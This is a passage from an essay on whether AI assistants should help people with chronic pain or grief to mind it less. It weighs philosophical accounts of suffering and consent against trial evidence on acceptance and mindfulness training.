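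Brady tries to show that disruption and suffering can each occur without the other. People who have just fallen in love can't think, eat or sleep properly, and they neglect their friends, yet they are blissful. An idle student whose parents have secretly decided to cut off his allowance may soon find his way of life disrupted, but he is hardly suffering yet. Conversely, a man might suffer with almost no disruption to what he does if he cries himself to sleep every night over a former partner but still gets up, goes for a run, does a good day's work and meets his friends.

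The last example is persuasive, because it is hard to deny that the man suffers and his agency seems intact. The case of love is weaker, because Corns could say that love redirects a person's agency more than it disrupts it. Brady also argues that only an account based on experience explains why pain is bad in itself. Chronic pain costs Britain's health service about £10 billion a year, on one estimate. This is a bad effect of pain, but it doesn't explain why pain is bad for the person in it, and Brady thinks the same is true of disrupted agency. Brady's argument is plausible for pain, but it is less clear that everything people call suffering must be bad in the same way.

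The disagreement would matter to anyone designing an assistant. Suppose that after some coaching the woman goes back to work and sees her friends again, but hates the pain as much as ever. She may well suffer less on Corns's theory, but just as much on Brady's. If coaching instead made her calm about the pain while she stayed at home in bed, she would probably suffer less on Brady's theory but not on Corns's.

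A defender of the attitude view can also give up the first premise and keep most of the argument, as long as minding makes an unpleasant experience worse. Reducing the minding would then be worth doing even if babies suffer without it and even if some unpleasantness is bad whether or not anyone minds it. But the defender would have to accept that a helper's job isn't finished when a person stops minding her back pain, because the pain itself still matters to some degree.

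### Is less suffering what matters?

The third premise is hard to find in Brady, who wrote a book in defence of suffering. Brady thinks people need to suffer to develop strength of character, and that suffering can itself be a good motive. Someone who minds his remorse keeps thinking about what he did wrong and apologises, while someone with mild remorse that doesn't bother him may be too lazy or selfish to do so. An assistant that helped the first person mind his remorse less might do his victim a disservice.

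Corns disagrees, but the argument happens to support the attitude view. According to Corns, the unpleasant feeling of remorse itself moves people to apologise. Wanting the feeling to stop adds nothing useful and may do harm, because people could also stop it by hardening their hearts. If so, a system could reduce how much people mind remorse without removing the feeling that moves them to apologise. Both things probably happen, and psychologists would have to find out which is more common.

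Kious attacks the premise more directly in *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, denying that suffering has special moral significance. Kious defines suffering as distress at a threat to something one cares about. A doctor who agreed would still have reason to relieve a patient's distress, but could not treat that as the main purpose of medicine.

A further problem is that people can be content while deprived. A man might spend thirty years in one room of a hostel, with bad teeth, no money and little company, and still be cheerful. He doesn't mind any of it, perhaps because he has come to want only what he can get. He is not suffering by Brady's definition, so if all that matters is that people suffer less, an assistant has no reason to help him.

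Epictetus would accept this, since he thinks poverty is not bad for anyone. Corns could say that the man suffers without knowing it, because there is so much he can't do. Neither reply is very comfortable, and it seems better to say that he isn't suffering but is still badly off, and that an assistant has good reason to find him a dentist. The third premise then becomes the weaker claim that suffering less is *one* of the things that matter. The argument still gives a reason to try to change how much people mind their experiences, but other reasons can outweigh it.

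### When nobody can change the cause

The fourth premise looks the safest. Nobody can undo a bereavement, and many people with chronic pain have tried everything their doctors can suggest. Gerrans suggests that some pain treatments fail because, in nonspecific chronic low back pain, the altered patterns of brain activity appear only in regions involved in emotion, not in those that handle signals of damage from the body. Gerrans concludes that the most effective treatments for chronic pain target how patients regulate and reappraise their emotions.

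If the woman has pain of this kind, there may be nothing in her back for a surgeon to repair, which is a good reason to try something like coaching. But it doesn't follow that coaching would change only her attitude and leave the pain as it was, because those brain regions may also help produce the unpleasantness. If they do, successful coaching would improve the experience, and a defender of the experience view would be just as pleased.

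The phrase "only at high cost" doesn't specify who bears the cost. An operation to fix the woman's back might be expensive for her insurer but well worth it to her. A chatbot can't operate or shorten a waiting list, but it can talk to her for almost nothing. If its developers count the costs to everyone involved, coaching will nearly always be the cheapest option, and the system will recommend acceptance to people who could have had treatment. The premise is convincing only if "high cost" refers mainly to the burdens on the woman herself, such as the risk of the operation, the side effects of the drugs and the months she would spend recovering.

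### How close AI proposals come

Some AI researchers already want systems to develop people's capacities as well as answer their requests. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, compares AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on illness and paid little attention to living well. The paper calls for AI systems that remain safe and also support human flourishing.

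Part of their proposal resembles acceptance coaching. They would judge a system by changes in its users' autonomy, skills and resilience as well as by passing moods. They suggest measuring "scaffolded success", in which the system helps someone complete a task while building the skills to do it without help. They worry about assistants that become what they call a crutch. By their standard, an assistant that taught the woman to get through a bad day by herself would do better than one she had to consult whenever her back hurt.

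But resilience differs from minding less, since a resilient person may be calm about her pain or may hate it and carry on. Laukkonen and colleagues mention that Buddhist traditions understand flourishing as freedom from craving and misperception rather than as a collection of good experiences, but they present this as one view among several, alongside Aristotle's and the Confucians'. They also think a flourishing life may include struggle and sometimes suffering, so they would not accept the third premise as a target for a system.

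They decline to choose among four theories of well-being, which define it as happiness, the satisfaction of desires, a list of goods such as friendship and achievement, or the exercise of virtues such as courage and self-mastery. A good system would recognise all four, because they tend to support one another. Virtues help people reach their goals, and reaching goals makes people satisfied and happy.

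Often they do. But suppose coaching leaves the woman's back pain as unpleasant as before, though she minds it much less. Someone who cares about self-mastery will call this a clear success, while someone who counts pleasant and unpleasant feelings will say that much of the problem remains. Someone who wants her desires satisfied will ask whether to count her old desire to be rid of the pain or her new one to get on with her life. Developers who recognise all four theories still won't know whether to reward the system for this result. Laukkonen and colleagues admit that where values fundamentally conflict, designing an AI system becomes "an inescapable exercise in normative choice".

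They would leave much of that choice to users and communities. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. An assistant that followed this advice would coach the woman in acceptance if she had asked for it, but not just because she would suffer less.

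## The case for leaving attitudes to the person

On the self-determination view, an assistant should wait for the woman with back pain to ask for coaching, even if coaching would make her suffer less. The best-known argument for this starts from a much more drastic change than learning to accept pain.

In 2006 the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined being offered a pill that would painlessly remove his commitments to his marriage, family, friends, philosophy and mountain biking. Afterwards he would want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These are easier to get than a good marriage or a sound philosophical argument, so he would get more of what he wanted over his lifetime.

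If the best life is the one with the most satisfied desire, Arneson should take the pill. John Rawls had already objected in 1982 to theories with this sort of implication, because they turn people into "bare persons", who would give up any conviction or loyalty for a new set that promised more satisfaction overall. It is hard to see how a bare person could love Sam, since they would give Sam up for anything more satisfying.

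Michael St. Jules, who writes about philosophy and animal welfare, offers a version of the case with more respectable new desires. The pill leaves Arneson wanting only to learn about the world, so he abandons Sam and spends his days happily reading about science. Nobody deceives him, and he would have had a very good life without the pill. St. Jules thinks the pill would still be worse for Arneson if he prefers not to take it, however much happier it made him. The attitudes Arneson has now, and would otherwise have kept, count against the change, and only attitudes that the pill creates would favour it.

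The argument appeals to the Platinum Rule, which is to treat others as they would have us treat them. Slipping the pill into Arneson's coffee breaks the rule at that moment, even if he is grateful afterwards. Leaving him alone never breaks it, because he never becomes the person who would have been grateful for the pill. The argument also lets Arneson take the pill himself if he cares more about his own satisfaction than about Sam and the rest.

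### Satisfying preferences and creating them

Such views are called preference-affecting. On these views, it is good to satisfy the preferences people already have, but there is no value in creating new preferences and then satisfying them. Brian Barry drew the distinction in 1989, adapting a slogan from population ethics that favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people.

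Suppose, using invented numbers, that Arneson's present desires would be satisfied to a level of 80 without the pill and 0 with it, and the new desires to a level of 100. If all satisfaction counts, taking the pill is better, by 100 to 80. On a preference-affecting view, only the loss of 80 counts. A compromise might give new desires half credit. This pill would then be worse than no pill, by 50 to 80, but a pill that satisfied the new desires to a level of 200 would be better, by 100 to 80. St. Jules rejects the compromise because it still imposes a trade that Arneson doesn't want.

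Derek Parfit's example of an addictive drug makes the principle attractive. You would wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection, and one would always be available. Neither the desire nor the injection would feel good or bad. You would have many satisfied desires, but hardly anyone would regard being given the drug as a favour.

This view is harder to state precisely than it looks. Suppose someone has tricked Arneson into taking the pill. Bringing him a science magazine is now a kindness, so his new desires must matter to some extent once he has them. But if satisfying those desires benefits him, his new life contains many benefits, and it is awkward to deny that the trickster gave him those too.

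It is also unclear when Arneson suffers his loss, since he no longer wants to be with Sam. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (2025) discusses the general problem that people often get what they wanted at a time when they no longer want it. If desires stop counting when they end, the pill removes the harm along with the desire, but St. Jules is undecided about whether they do stop counting.

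Dorsey (2018), in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, avoids some of this by asking what people have reason to do rather than how well off they end up. His example is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and would pass the final tests. She could instead take a pill that made her content to stay a pilot. Dorsey thinks her reasons come from what would be good for her independently of taking the pill, which includes going into space, and the pill would give her none of those goods.

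The drawback is that Faith might have no self-interested reason to take a pill that would leave her better off, which sounds close to a contradiction. But developers mainly need to know what their system should do. They could refuse to reward it for creating easily satisfied desires even if they haven't decided whether Arneson's second life is better than his first.

### Simpler explanations of what is wrong with the pill

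One might object that the case doesn't need a new theory of preferences, because the pill would be good for Arneson and he is just wrong about it. St. Jules agrees that people misjudge their own good, for example when they don't know the consequences of a choice, neglect their future selves or ignore some of their own feelings. A young man who refuses to save for retirement neglects his older self, who will want the money. But the contented reader of science will exist only if Arneson takes the pill, so Arneson doesn't neglect anyone by refusing it.

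This is a good answer for Arneson, but it doesn't fully apply to the woman with back pain. If nothing changes, she will still mind her pain next year. In turning down coaching, she may be making the ordinary mistake of underestimating how bad another year of fighting the pain will be for her.

Deontologists, who believe that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, offer another explanation. They can say that the pill would benefit Arneson but that nobody may give it to him without his consent. St. Jules asks for whose sake people would then withhold the pill, since if it is better for Arneson, they are not withholding it for his benefit. And a rule against drugging him yourself does not by itself give you a reason to stop others from doing it.

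Yetter Chappell (2022) argues in *Preference and Prevention* that we must give up such rules in general. Anyone who takes a ban on killing seriously should hope that people obey it, even when one killing would prevent five others. But Yetter Chappell argues that someone who hopes for this cannot also think it matters much whether the one killing, if it happens, prevents the five.

That is a serious problem for deontologists, though they might deny that taking a rule seriously means wanting everyone to obey it whatever happens. It is easier to say whom the rule is for. A doctor may accept a patient's refusal of a blood transfusion even when she is sure he would live longer and more happily with it. She does so out of respect for his say over his own life, and that is a way of acting for his sake. So the self-determination view can still hold even if preference-affecting theories of well-being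 turn out to be false.

Two practical reasons also support leaving attitudes to the person. Nobody can be sure that a change of attitude will make someone happier, and people who override consent lose the trust of others. St. Jules accepts both points but thinks the pill would be worse for Arneson even if neither applied. I suspect they are reason enough for today's assistants to ask first. A chatbot's guess about how the woman will feel in a year is unreliable, and she would confide in it less if she learned that it was quietly adjusting her attitudes. But as systems get better at prediction, uncertainty gives them less reason to ask.

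Finally, perhaps nobody can compare Arneson's two lives, because he would judge them by such different desires. In a passage that St. Jules quotes, Arneson writes that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. Then we would also have no reason, for the friend's sake, to prevent the accident. This seems wrong, since most people would knock the pill out of the friend's hand. Also, if one man's desires before and after a pill are too different to compare, two people's desires may be too, and then a helper could hardly ever say who needed help more.

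### From the pill to acceptance training

No such pill exists. St. Jules expects that people may one day be able to reprogram artificial minds this thoroughly, but an assistant that talks to someone about back pain has far less power. Its aim is also different, since the pill removes Arneson's goals, while acceptance coaching may leave all of the woman's goals in place. She can still want her garden, her job, her friends and a back that doesn't hurt. If coaching works as intended, it does nothing to her that resembles leaving Sam.

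Acceptance coaching also differs from the minor brain surgery that Forrester (2024) imagines in *The Desire Machine*, in which a machine makes people want everything that actually happens. Because they have no frustrated desires left, they have no motive to do anything and sink into lethargy. The woman would come out of the machine wanting her back to hurt, which acceptance coaching does not aim for.

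So the part of the argument about lost attachments mostly doesn't apply here, though a modified version of the part about credit does. Minding is itself a desire, so if coaching weakens it while the unpleasant experience continues, the woman still hasn't got what she wanted, though she now wants it less actively. Developers who counted this as a success in itself would have to count the pill that stopped Faith wanting to go into space as a success too.

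Coaching can still benefit the woman by getting her other things she wants. She may sleep better, snap at her children less and manage an afternoon in the garden. Minding her pain may also make her miserable, and she would like that to stop. She may even have a second-order desire, in Frankfurt's sense, to be rid of the minding. On a preference-affecting view, all of this can count fully as a benefit, because the coaching serves preferences she had before it began.

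Dorsey discusses a related case in which someone could swap an unachievable desire, little more than a whim, for one that is easy to satisfy. Dorsey sees no mistake in the swap if the person would prefer it or is indifferent. Minding back pain is more than a whim, since it can dominate a life, but few people are attached to minding it the way Arneson is attached to Sam.

A helper who wants to change the woman's attitude must therefore be able to name something she already wants that the change would give her. This will be easy with most people who have chronic pain, though the helper will usually have to ask them.

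### Grief and anger that seem fitting

The argument is nearly as strong for the widower who would refuse a pill to stop him minding his grief. The pill would take away something he values, much as Arneson would lose his love for Sam.

St. Jules adds that grief is a preference about the person who died, and medication does not satisfy that preference. St. Jules feels the same about sadness over suffering elsewhere in the world, and would not be grateful to someone who removed the sadness but left the suffering. A grieving person may also want the grief itself to stop, which is a separate preference that a helper can take into account. The widower has this preference but has decided not to act on it.

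An assistant can still help him. He may want to sleep through the night, or to get through his daughter's wedding without breaking down. He can ask for help with these things and refuse it with the rest. An assistant that aimed only to make him mind less would have no reason to respect that choice.

Anger is more complicated because it often comes with a demand. Suppose a warehouse worker hurt his back on a lift that his employer knew was faulty. He thinks his anger is fitting, and he wants the employer to repair the lift before someone else gets hurt. He might welcome coaching to accept the pain but be appalled if it also encouraged him to accept what the employer did. Coaching could easily do both, because every twinge reminds him of the lift.

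If his anger rests on a mistake, perhaps because an engineer had inspected the lift the day before and found nothing wrong, the assistant should tell him so, since he presumably wants to be angry only at people who deserve it. Or he may be right about the employer and still want to be rid of his anger because it is ruining his evenings. On the self-determination view, he may ask for help with it, and nobody should tell him that he has a duty to stay angry.

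### Badly formed attitudes, therapy and moral education

People don't choose most of the influences that form their attitudes. Imagine another patient, whose parents taught her that pain is a punishment and that complaining is shameful. She refuses treatment and has no wish to think differently. The self-determination view seems to protect her attitude as firmly as it protects Arneson's love for Sam.

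Forrester points out that bad desires can cohere very well with the rest of what a person wants, so discounting only the desires that don't cohere would leave some bad ones in place. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted his other desires, and someone with no desires at all is perfectly consistent. The patient's shame may likewise fit everything else she believes about herself.

Forrester proposes that desires can be fitting or unfitting, as fear is fitting when its object is dangerous. Satisfying a desire adds more to a person's well-being the more desirable its object is. What is desirable can differ between creatures, so it is fitting for a dog to want dog food but not for Forrester. This explains why the desire machine is bad for people, who would come out of it wanting every injustice in the world. It could also explain why the patient gains little from getting the punishment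 she thinks she deserves.

But someone has to judge which desires are fitting. If the assistant judges this and then corrects the patient's desires, the patient has little self-determination left. Discounting attitudes because of where they came from would not be much better, since nearly everyone's attitudes come partly from an upbringing they didn't choose.

The best reply is that the assistant can argue with her. It can tell her that her pain has a physical cause, that doctors can treat it, and that most people would not think less of her for complaining. It can ask why she thinks she deserves to hurt. This may change her mind, but it does so by giving her reasons she can examine and reject. A real drawback of the view is that if she rejects them, the assistant has to leave her in pain that it could perhaps have talked her out of by less honest means.

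Therapy and moral education raise a similar problem. Forrester notes that if people should judge changes in their desires by the desires they already have, almost any change looks like a mistake, including giving up what we wanted as children. St. Jules replies that a child who discovers a love of music was often disposed to enjoy it all along, so parents who give her lessons are satisfying something already in her. This seems right about music, and it might also apply to a depressed man who has stopped wanting anything, if he would enjoy seeing his friends again once he was well.

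It is hard to limit this reasoning. If a disposition that appears only after six months of therapy was already the depressed man's own, a defender of the pill could say that Arneson was always disposed to enjoy sermons and only needed the right chemical. A simpler reason to treat the depressed man is that he is miserable and will probably stay miserable without treatment. Therapists can justify helping him on that basis, without counting his new interests as a benefit.

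Moral education differs because a teacher who gets a bully to care about the children he torments does it largely for their sake. An argument about what is good for the person whose attitudes change cannot rule this out. Parents and teachers also have responsibilities towards children that an assistant doesn't have towards the adults who use it. So the objection defeats a general ban on changing attitudes without a request, but it is much weaker against a rule for assistants that work with competent adults.

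The rule gives less guidance about people who cannot make a request, such as babies and people with advanced dementia. Carers have to go by what these people seem to like and dislike, and by what would be good for them.

### What a valid request needs

Adults often ask other people to help change their own attitudes. A man whose daughter lives abroad may ask a therapist to help him stop being afraid of flying. None of the objections to Arneson's pill apply to helping him.

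The assistant may describe and offer acceptance training without being asked, because a person who has never heard of it can't ask for it. But it shouldn't treat every request for help as permission to change the person's attitude. When the woman with back pain asks for help with her pain, she may well want a physiotherapist.

She must also be free to refuse. If her insurer pays for physiotherapy only after she has finished a course in acceptance, her enrolment is little evidence that she wants to mind her pain less. An assistant that suggested the course again every evening after she had said no would also put pressure on her, though less. She should be able to accept part of the offer, as the widower might, without accepting the rest.

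Providing a way to reverse the change is difficult. After taking the pill, Arneson would not want his old desires back, so giving him an antidote to take whenever he liked would be useless. Yet if he did take it, he might go back to Sam and regard the episode as a terrible mistake. His contentment after the first pill is therefore poor evidence that he had a real chance to reverse its effects.

A way back for the woman would require some arrangements in advance. She could list what she wants to keep, such as her determination to get a diagnosis, and set a date to review the list with her sister. The coaching could also proceed in small steps, so that she can judge each one before her attitudes have changed much. Acceptance training has an advantage over the pill here because she can stop practising it, although some of its effects may last.

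Above all, she needs to know the alternatives, including treatments the assistant can't provide and the option of doing nothing for now. If she asks for coaching only because nobody has told her that a specialist might be able to treat her back, she has not really chosen acceptance over treatment. She also needs a realistic idea of what the coaching might do for her. The assistant should be able to tell her whether people who learn acceptance usually end up with less pain, with the same pain and less distress, or with neither benefit, which requires evidence from trials.

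## Does acceptance training reduce suffering while the sensation stays the same?

Researchers have tested acceptance and mindfulness training on patients with chronic pain and on healthy volunteers exposed to painful heat or electric shocks. They have seldom asked either group directly how much they minded the pain. The measures they use instead vary in how closely they relate to minding pain, and one can change while the others do not.

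| Measure | What people report | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How strong the sensation is | The sensation |
| Unpleasantness | How bad the pain feels | The experience, and possibly minding |
| Aversion | How much they want to avoid the stimulus and the experience of it | The closest thing to minding |
| Pain acceptance | How far they get on with life despite pain, and how willing they are to have it | Partly attitude, partly activity |
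| Interference | How much pain gets in the way of sleep, work, walking, mood and so on | Daily life |
| Distress | Symptoms of anxiety and depression | Mood, whatever its cause |

Laboratory researchers mostly compare the intensity of pain with its unpleasantness. When training lowers unpleasantness but not intensity, people may mind the pain less, but it may also feel less bad, which would fit the experience view. The best evidence for the attitude view would be people who mind their pain less even though it is as strong and unpleasant as before.

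### Experienced meditators

Ratings of unpleasantness diverge from ratings of intensity most clearly in people who have meditated for years. *Differential effects on pain intensity and unpleasantness of two meditation practices* (Perlman et al., 2010) compared how long-term meditators and novices rated painful heat while meditating in two ways. In focused attention, they concentrated on a cross, away from the heat. In open monitoring, they observed what they felt without judging or reacting to it. During open monitoring, the long-term meditators found the heat less unpleasant than the novices did, but not significantly less intense. Focused attention had no significant effects, so distraction alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

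In 2013, Lutz and colleagues found a similar split between 14 experts and 14 novices, according to *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief*. *The neural mechanisms of mindfulness-based pain relief* reports that the experts had practised for more than 10,000 hours and the novices for a week at home. In the experts, parts of the brain such as the anterior insula were less active before the heat and more active during it. *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators* suggests that experts may dread pain less beforehand and be more open to it when it comes.

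Zorn and colleagues later compared Buddhist practitioners with novices, and again only the unpleasantness ratings differed. *Mind-body practices, interoception and pain* adds that the best predictor of a low rating was cognitive defusion, the ability to treat a thought such as "I can't stand this" as a passing event rather than a fact.

A larger comparison found that long-term meditators rated pain as less intense as well as less unpleasant, though the difference in unpleasantness was about twice as big. *Neural Signatures of Pain Modulation in Short-Term and Long-Term Mindfulness Training* (Wielgosz et al., 2022) compared 30 long-term meditators with 115 people who had never meditated. On a 20-point scale, the meditators rated painful heat 1.6 points lower for intensity and 3.6 points lower for unpleasantness. In standard deviations (d), these gaps were 0.54 and 1.05. Researchers usually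 count 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Some of the earlier studies may have been too small to detect a difference in intensity. With 14 people in each group, a study will usually miss a gap of half a standard deviation.

Researchers can't randomly assign people to 10,000 hours of meditation, so all of these studies compare people who chose to meditate with people who didn't. Those who find discomfort easy to bear may be more likely to keep attending silent retreats. Among the 30 meditators, those with more hours on retreat rated the heat as less intense, but hours of daily practice were not linked to lower ratings.

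### When people rate their aversion

*The Two Arrows of Pain* (Nicolardi, Simione and colleagues, 2022) came closest to measuring how much people mind pain. It tested the Buddhist idea that mental reactions add a second pain to the first. The researchers recruited 12 monks and nuns from monasteries in England and Italy, who averaged about 26,000 hours of meditation practice, and 12 people with about 130 hours. Each person received 120 brief electric shocks to the back of the left hand, at a strength they had rated as moderately painful. A quarter of the shocks came during rest, and the others during focused attention, open monitoring or loving-kindness meditation, in which people practise friendliness towards themselves and whatever they are experiencing.

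After every shock, the participants rated their pain, their aversion, and their identification with the pain from 0 to 100. The pain rating combined intensity and unpleasantness. Aversion meant wanting to avoid the shock and the experience of it, and identification meant feeling the pain as "my pain".

In the less experienced group, aversion was between 9 and 13 points lower during meditation than at rest. Pain was between 6 and 9 points lower, though the drop during focused attention was not statistically significant. The two mostly fell together. Aversion fell three or four points further than pain in every kind of meditation, but a difference that small could easily be chance in a group of 12.

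The monks and nuns reported about as much aversion when they meditated as when they rested. Nicolardi and colleagues also found no significant difference in aversion between the groups, so a lasting ease with pain doesn't seem to explain why meditating made little difference. The monks and nuns did have a higher pain threshold, meaning they could take a stronger shock before they called it painful. On this evidence, people with decades of practice differ more clearly in how strong a shock must be to hurt them than in how much they want a painful shock to stop.

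Nicolardi and colleagues also tried to find out whether aversion makes pain worse. They used a technique called Granger causality, which tests whether one series of ratings helps to predict another. For aversion and pain, the idea is to fit

pain(t) = a + b × pain(t − 1) + c × aversion(t − 1) + error,

where t is the number of the shock. If the prediction is better with the aversion term than without it, aversion is said to "Granger-cause" pain. Among the monks and nuns, aversion helped to predict pain on the next shock and pain helped to predict aversion. In the less experienced group, pain predicted later aversion, but aversion told the researchers nothing about later pain.

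Nicolardi and colleagues suspect that aversion affects pain in everyone, and that the less experienced group didn't notice their own aversion well enough for the effect to show. They may be right, but their explanation relies on trusting the group whose answers fit the theory. The technique also doesn't prove causation, despite its name. If someone gradually got tired and irritable, for example, their mood could affect both ratings at different speeds.

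If aversion to pain does make the pain worse, however, the experience view and the attitude view will often recommend the same thing, because coaching the woman with back pain to mind it less would also reduce the pain itself later.

### What beginners can do

In *Acceptance-Based Emotion Regulation Reduces Subjective and Physiological Pain Responses*, Haspert, Wieser and colleagues (2020) tested how well ordinary people can use acceptance after a few minutes of instruction. They gave each of 30 healthy volunteers 24 ten-second bursts of heat on the forearm, one degree above the person's pain threshold. Before each burst, a screen showed either "ACCEPT" or "PERCEIVE". "ACCEPT" meant letting their feelings run their natural course, perhaps by picturing clouds in the sky. "PERCEIVE" meant feeling the pain as it was, without using any strategy.

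When the volunteers were accepting the pain, they rated it as less intense (d = 0.22) and less unpleasant (d = 0.48). The effect on unpleasantness was significantly larger. So even beginners can reduce the unpleasantness of pain a little more than its intensity, but the intensity also falls.

One problem is that the volunteers knew which bursts they were supposed to find easier. After each burst in the acceptance condition, they also had to rate how well they had regulated the pain. That question strongly hinted at the result the researchers hoped for, and it fits poorly with trying to let pain be. Bodily measures gave only weak support. Heart rate was lower in the acceptance condition, but only for a few seconds and only after the heat had ended. Skin conductance, a sign of arousal, did not differ.

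Haspert and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which acceptance outperformed other strategies mainly in raising pain tolerance, or how much pain people are willing to put up with. The results for pain intensity were mixed. People who mind pain less should tolerate more of it, but people can also tolerate more through willpower.

A full course might do more. Wielgosz and colleagues, who studied the long-term meditators, also ran a randomised trial with beginners. One group took mindfulness-based stress reduction, the standard eight-week course. A second took a health course of the same length, with expert teachers, a supportive group and the same expectation of benefit, but no mindfulness. A third went on a waiting list. The researchers had usable results from 91 people.

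The mindfulness course was no better than the health course at reducing either intensity (d = −0.08) or unpleasantness (d = 0.04). Compared with the waiting list, unpleasantness fell by 0.39 standard deviations after the mindfulness course and by 0.44 after the health course, and only the second figure was statistically significant. (The paper's abstract gives 0.45 and 0.55 for these comparisons, but in its tables those are the changes within each group.)

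This result weakens the case that acceptance is a special skill, because people on the health course did not practise it and still came to find the heat less unpleasant. Something that both courses provided, such as company, the teacher's attention or the hope of feeling better, may have helped them. But the test may understate what mindfulness can do, because healthy people who feel a few seconds of heat on the wrist don't have much to accept. Someone who has been in pain for years has much more, including the fear that it will never end.

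### Expectation and sham mindfulness

A better way to test the role of hope is to give people sham mindfulness. *How do placebo effects contribute to mindfulness-based analgesia* (Davies and colleagues, 2022) did this with 153 healthy adults. Some had six 20-minute sessions of real mindfulness, some had six sessions of a sham version, and others had no sessions. Within each of the first two groups, the researchers told some people that they were getting mindfulness and others that they were getting a sham.

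People who had any kind of session rated painful heat as less intense and less unpleasant than people who had none, and they tolerated more of it. But real mindfulness did no better than sham mindfulness.

The randomised part of the experiment doesn't show that expecting relief brings relief. The researchers randomly varied what people were told about their training, which raised expectations as planned but had no overall effect on pain. People who believed they had received real mindfulness did tolerate more pain, and their higher expectations accounted for this statistically. But the link with belief might run the other way, if people who were coping well concluded that they must have received the real training. The firmer result is that the mindfulness in these sessions added no detectable benefit.

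Other experiments had different results. *Pain, mindfulness, and placebo* (Lopes, Sampaio and Tavares, 2024) describes a study of 93 people by Davies and colleagues. Neither real nor sham mindfulness lowered pain ratings compared with no treatment, but real mindfulness did lower unpleasantness compared with the sham. *Neurobiological Aspects of Mindfulness in Pain Autoregulation* reports that participants in another study got no pain relief from mindfulness training when researchers avoided the word "pain" so as not to raise hopes of relief.

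The strongest evidence that mindfulness is more than a placebo comes from researchers in San Diego and at Dartmouth College, who combined two trials with a total of 115 healthy people. The US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health funded the work and summarises it in *Mindfulness Meditation and Placebo Modulate Different Brain Patterns To Reduce Pain* (2024). Each participant had four sessions of either mindfulness, sham mindfulness, a placebo cream or an audiobook. Mindfulness reduced both the intensity and the unpleasantness of pain more than any of the alternatives did. It is unclear why this sham was easier to beat than the one Davies and colleagues used, but chance may have played some part, since only 20 people received this sham.

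### What brain signatures add

The same researchers scanned the participants' brains, which might seem to avoid the problem of hope and hints. They looked for brain signatures, patterns of activity across the brain that scientists have trained computers to recognise. The neurologic pain signature (NPS) tracks the pain that comes from the strength of a stimulus. A second signature, SIIPS1, tracks the part of people's pain ratings that stimulus strength doesn't explain, and it draws more on regions involved in thought and emotion.

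Placebos seem to affect only SIIPS1. *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes* reports that, in an experiment with 392 people, a placebo relieved pain and lowered SIIPS1 but did not change the NPS. In the combined trials, mindfulness lowered the NPS, while sham mindfulness and the placebo cream did not. Kober and colleagues reported in 2019 that the NPS also fell when people who had never meditated practised mindful acceptance. In the trial by Wielgosz and colleagues, the NPS fell after the mindfulness course compared with the health course (d = −0.43), but this result was barely statistically significant, and people's ratings showed no such difference.

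So mindfulness probably does something that a placebo doesn't. But this finding fits poorly with the attitude view, because the NPS is the signature that tracks the sensation. If the scans are accurate, beginners who practise mindfulness are partly reducing the pain itself.

The signatures are too crude to settle the matter. Among the people whom Wielgosz and colleagues scanned, each signature distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth only 77 per cent of the time. The long-term meditators found the heat much less unpleasant but did not differ from other people on either signature. Ratings and signatures can therefore each change without the other. In 2022 there was also no signature for chronic pain, so a developer can't use these signatures to check what the woman with back pain says about it.

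### A trial with back patients

Unlike volunteers, patients can't escape their pain by leaving the laboratory. *Effectiveness of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy (ACT)* (Castaño-Asins, Sanabria-Mazo and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant trial for the woman, which took place in Barcelona. The patients had worn or damaged lower spines, had been in pain for about seven years on average and were waiting for a first operation. Half of them joined online ACT groups, which met for 90 minutes a week for eight weeks before the operation. There they discussed how attempts to control pain can backfire, worked out what they valued, practised stepping back from difficult thoughts and made plans to act on their values. The other half had only their usual care of medication and general advice.

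These are the average scores at the start and after the eight weeks, when nobody had yet had surgery:

| Measure and range | ACT and usual care | Usual care only |
|---|---|---|
| Pain severity (0–10) | 6.04 → 6.34 | 6.61 → 6.89 |
| Interference with daily life (0–10) | 7.71 → 5.75 | 8.26 → 8.42 |
| Anxiety and depression (0–42) | 21.46 → 11.65 | 17.71 → 21.04 |
| Catastrophising about pain (0–52) | 33.58 → 22.96 | 31.29 → 32.68 |
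| Pain acceptance (0–120) | 32.69 → 61.38 | 34.96 → 32.00 |

Pain severity hardly changed in either group, while the other measures all improved a good deal with ACT. The severity scale runs from "no pain" to "pain as bad as you can imagine", which doesn't separate intensity from unpleasantness, so a large fall in either would probably have shown up. The pain was apparently as bad as before but upset and hindered people much less, which is about as close as the clinical evidence gets to what the attitude view predicts. Brady would presumably look first at the patients' distress scores, and Corns, who thinks of suffering as disrupted agency, at their interference scores. Both improved. An assistant that learned only from weekly pain ratings would have concluded that the therapy was useless.

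There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Castaño-Asins and colleagues randomised 91 patients but analysed only 54. They excluded ten who turned out to have had back surgery before and 27 who never had the planned operation. Seventeen of those 27 were in the ACT group and 10 in the other, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. They say that an analysis of all the patients showed a similar pattern.

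The comparison with usual care is a bigger weakness. The ACT patients had twelve hours of company and expert attention that the others did not. In the mindfulness trial, a health course did just as well as mindfulness, so it would be rash to credit all of the improvement here to acceptance. The study's first author, a psychiatrist, led all the groups and gave patients their first questionnaires. Every outcome was self-reported. Some of the distress may also have been about the operation. Patients without ACT became more anxious and depressed as they waited for it, and the last ACT session was partly about preparing for surgery.

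The effects are also suspiciously large. The rise in acceptance was about three standard deviations, several times what other trials find. Six months after surgery, 96 per cent of the ACT patients and only 29 per cent of the others had improved by at least one point on interference. But the others' average interference score had fallen by about two and a half points by then. For both figures to be right, a few of those patients must have improved enormously while most barely changed. That is possible, but it makes me wary of the claim that one extra patient benefits for every two who get the therapy.

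### Was it acceptance that helped?

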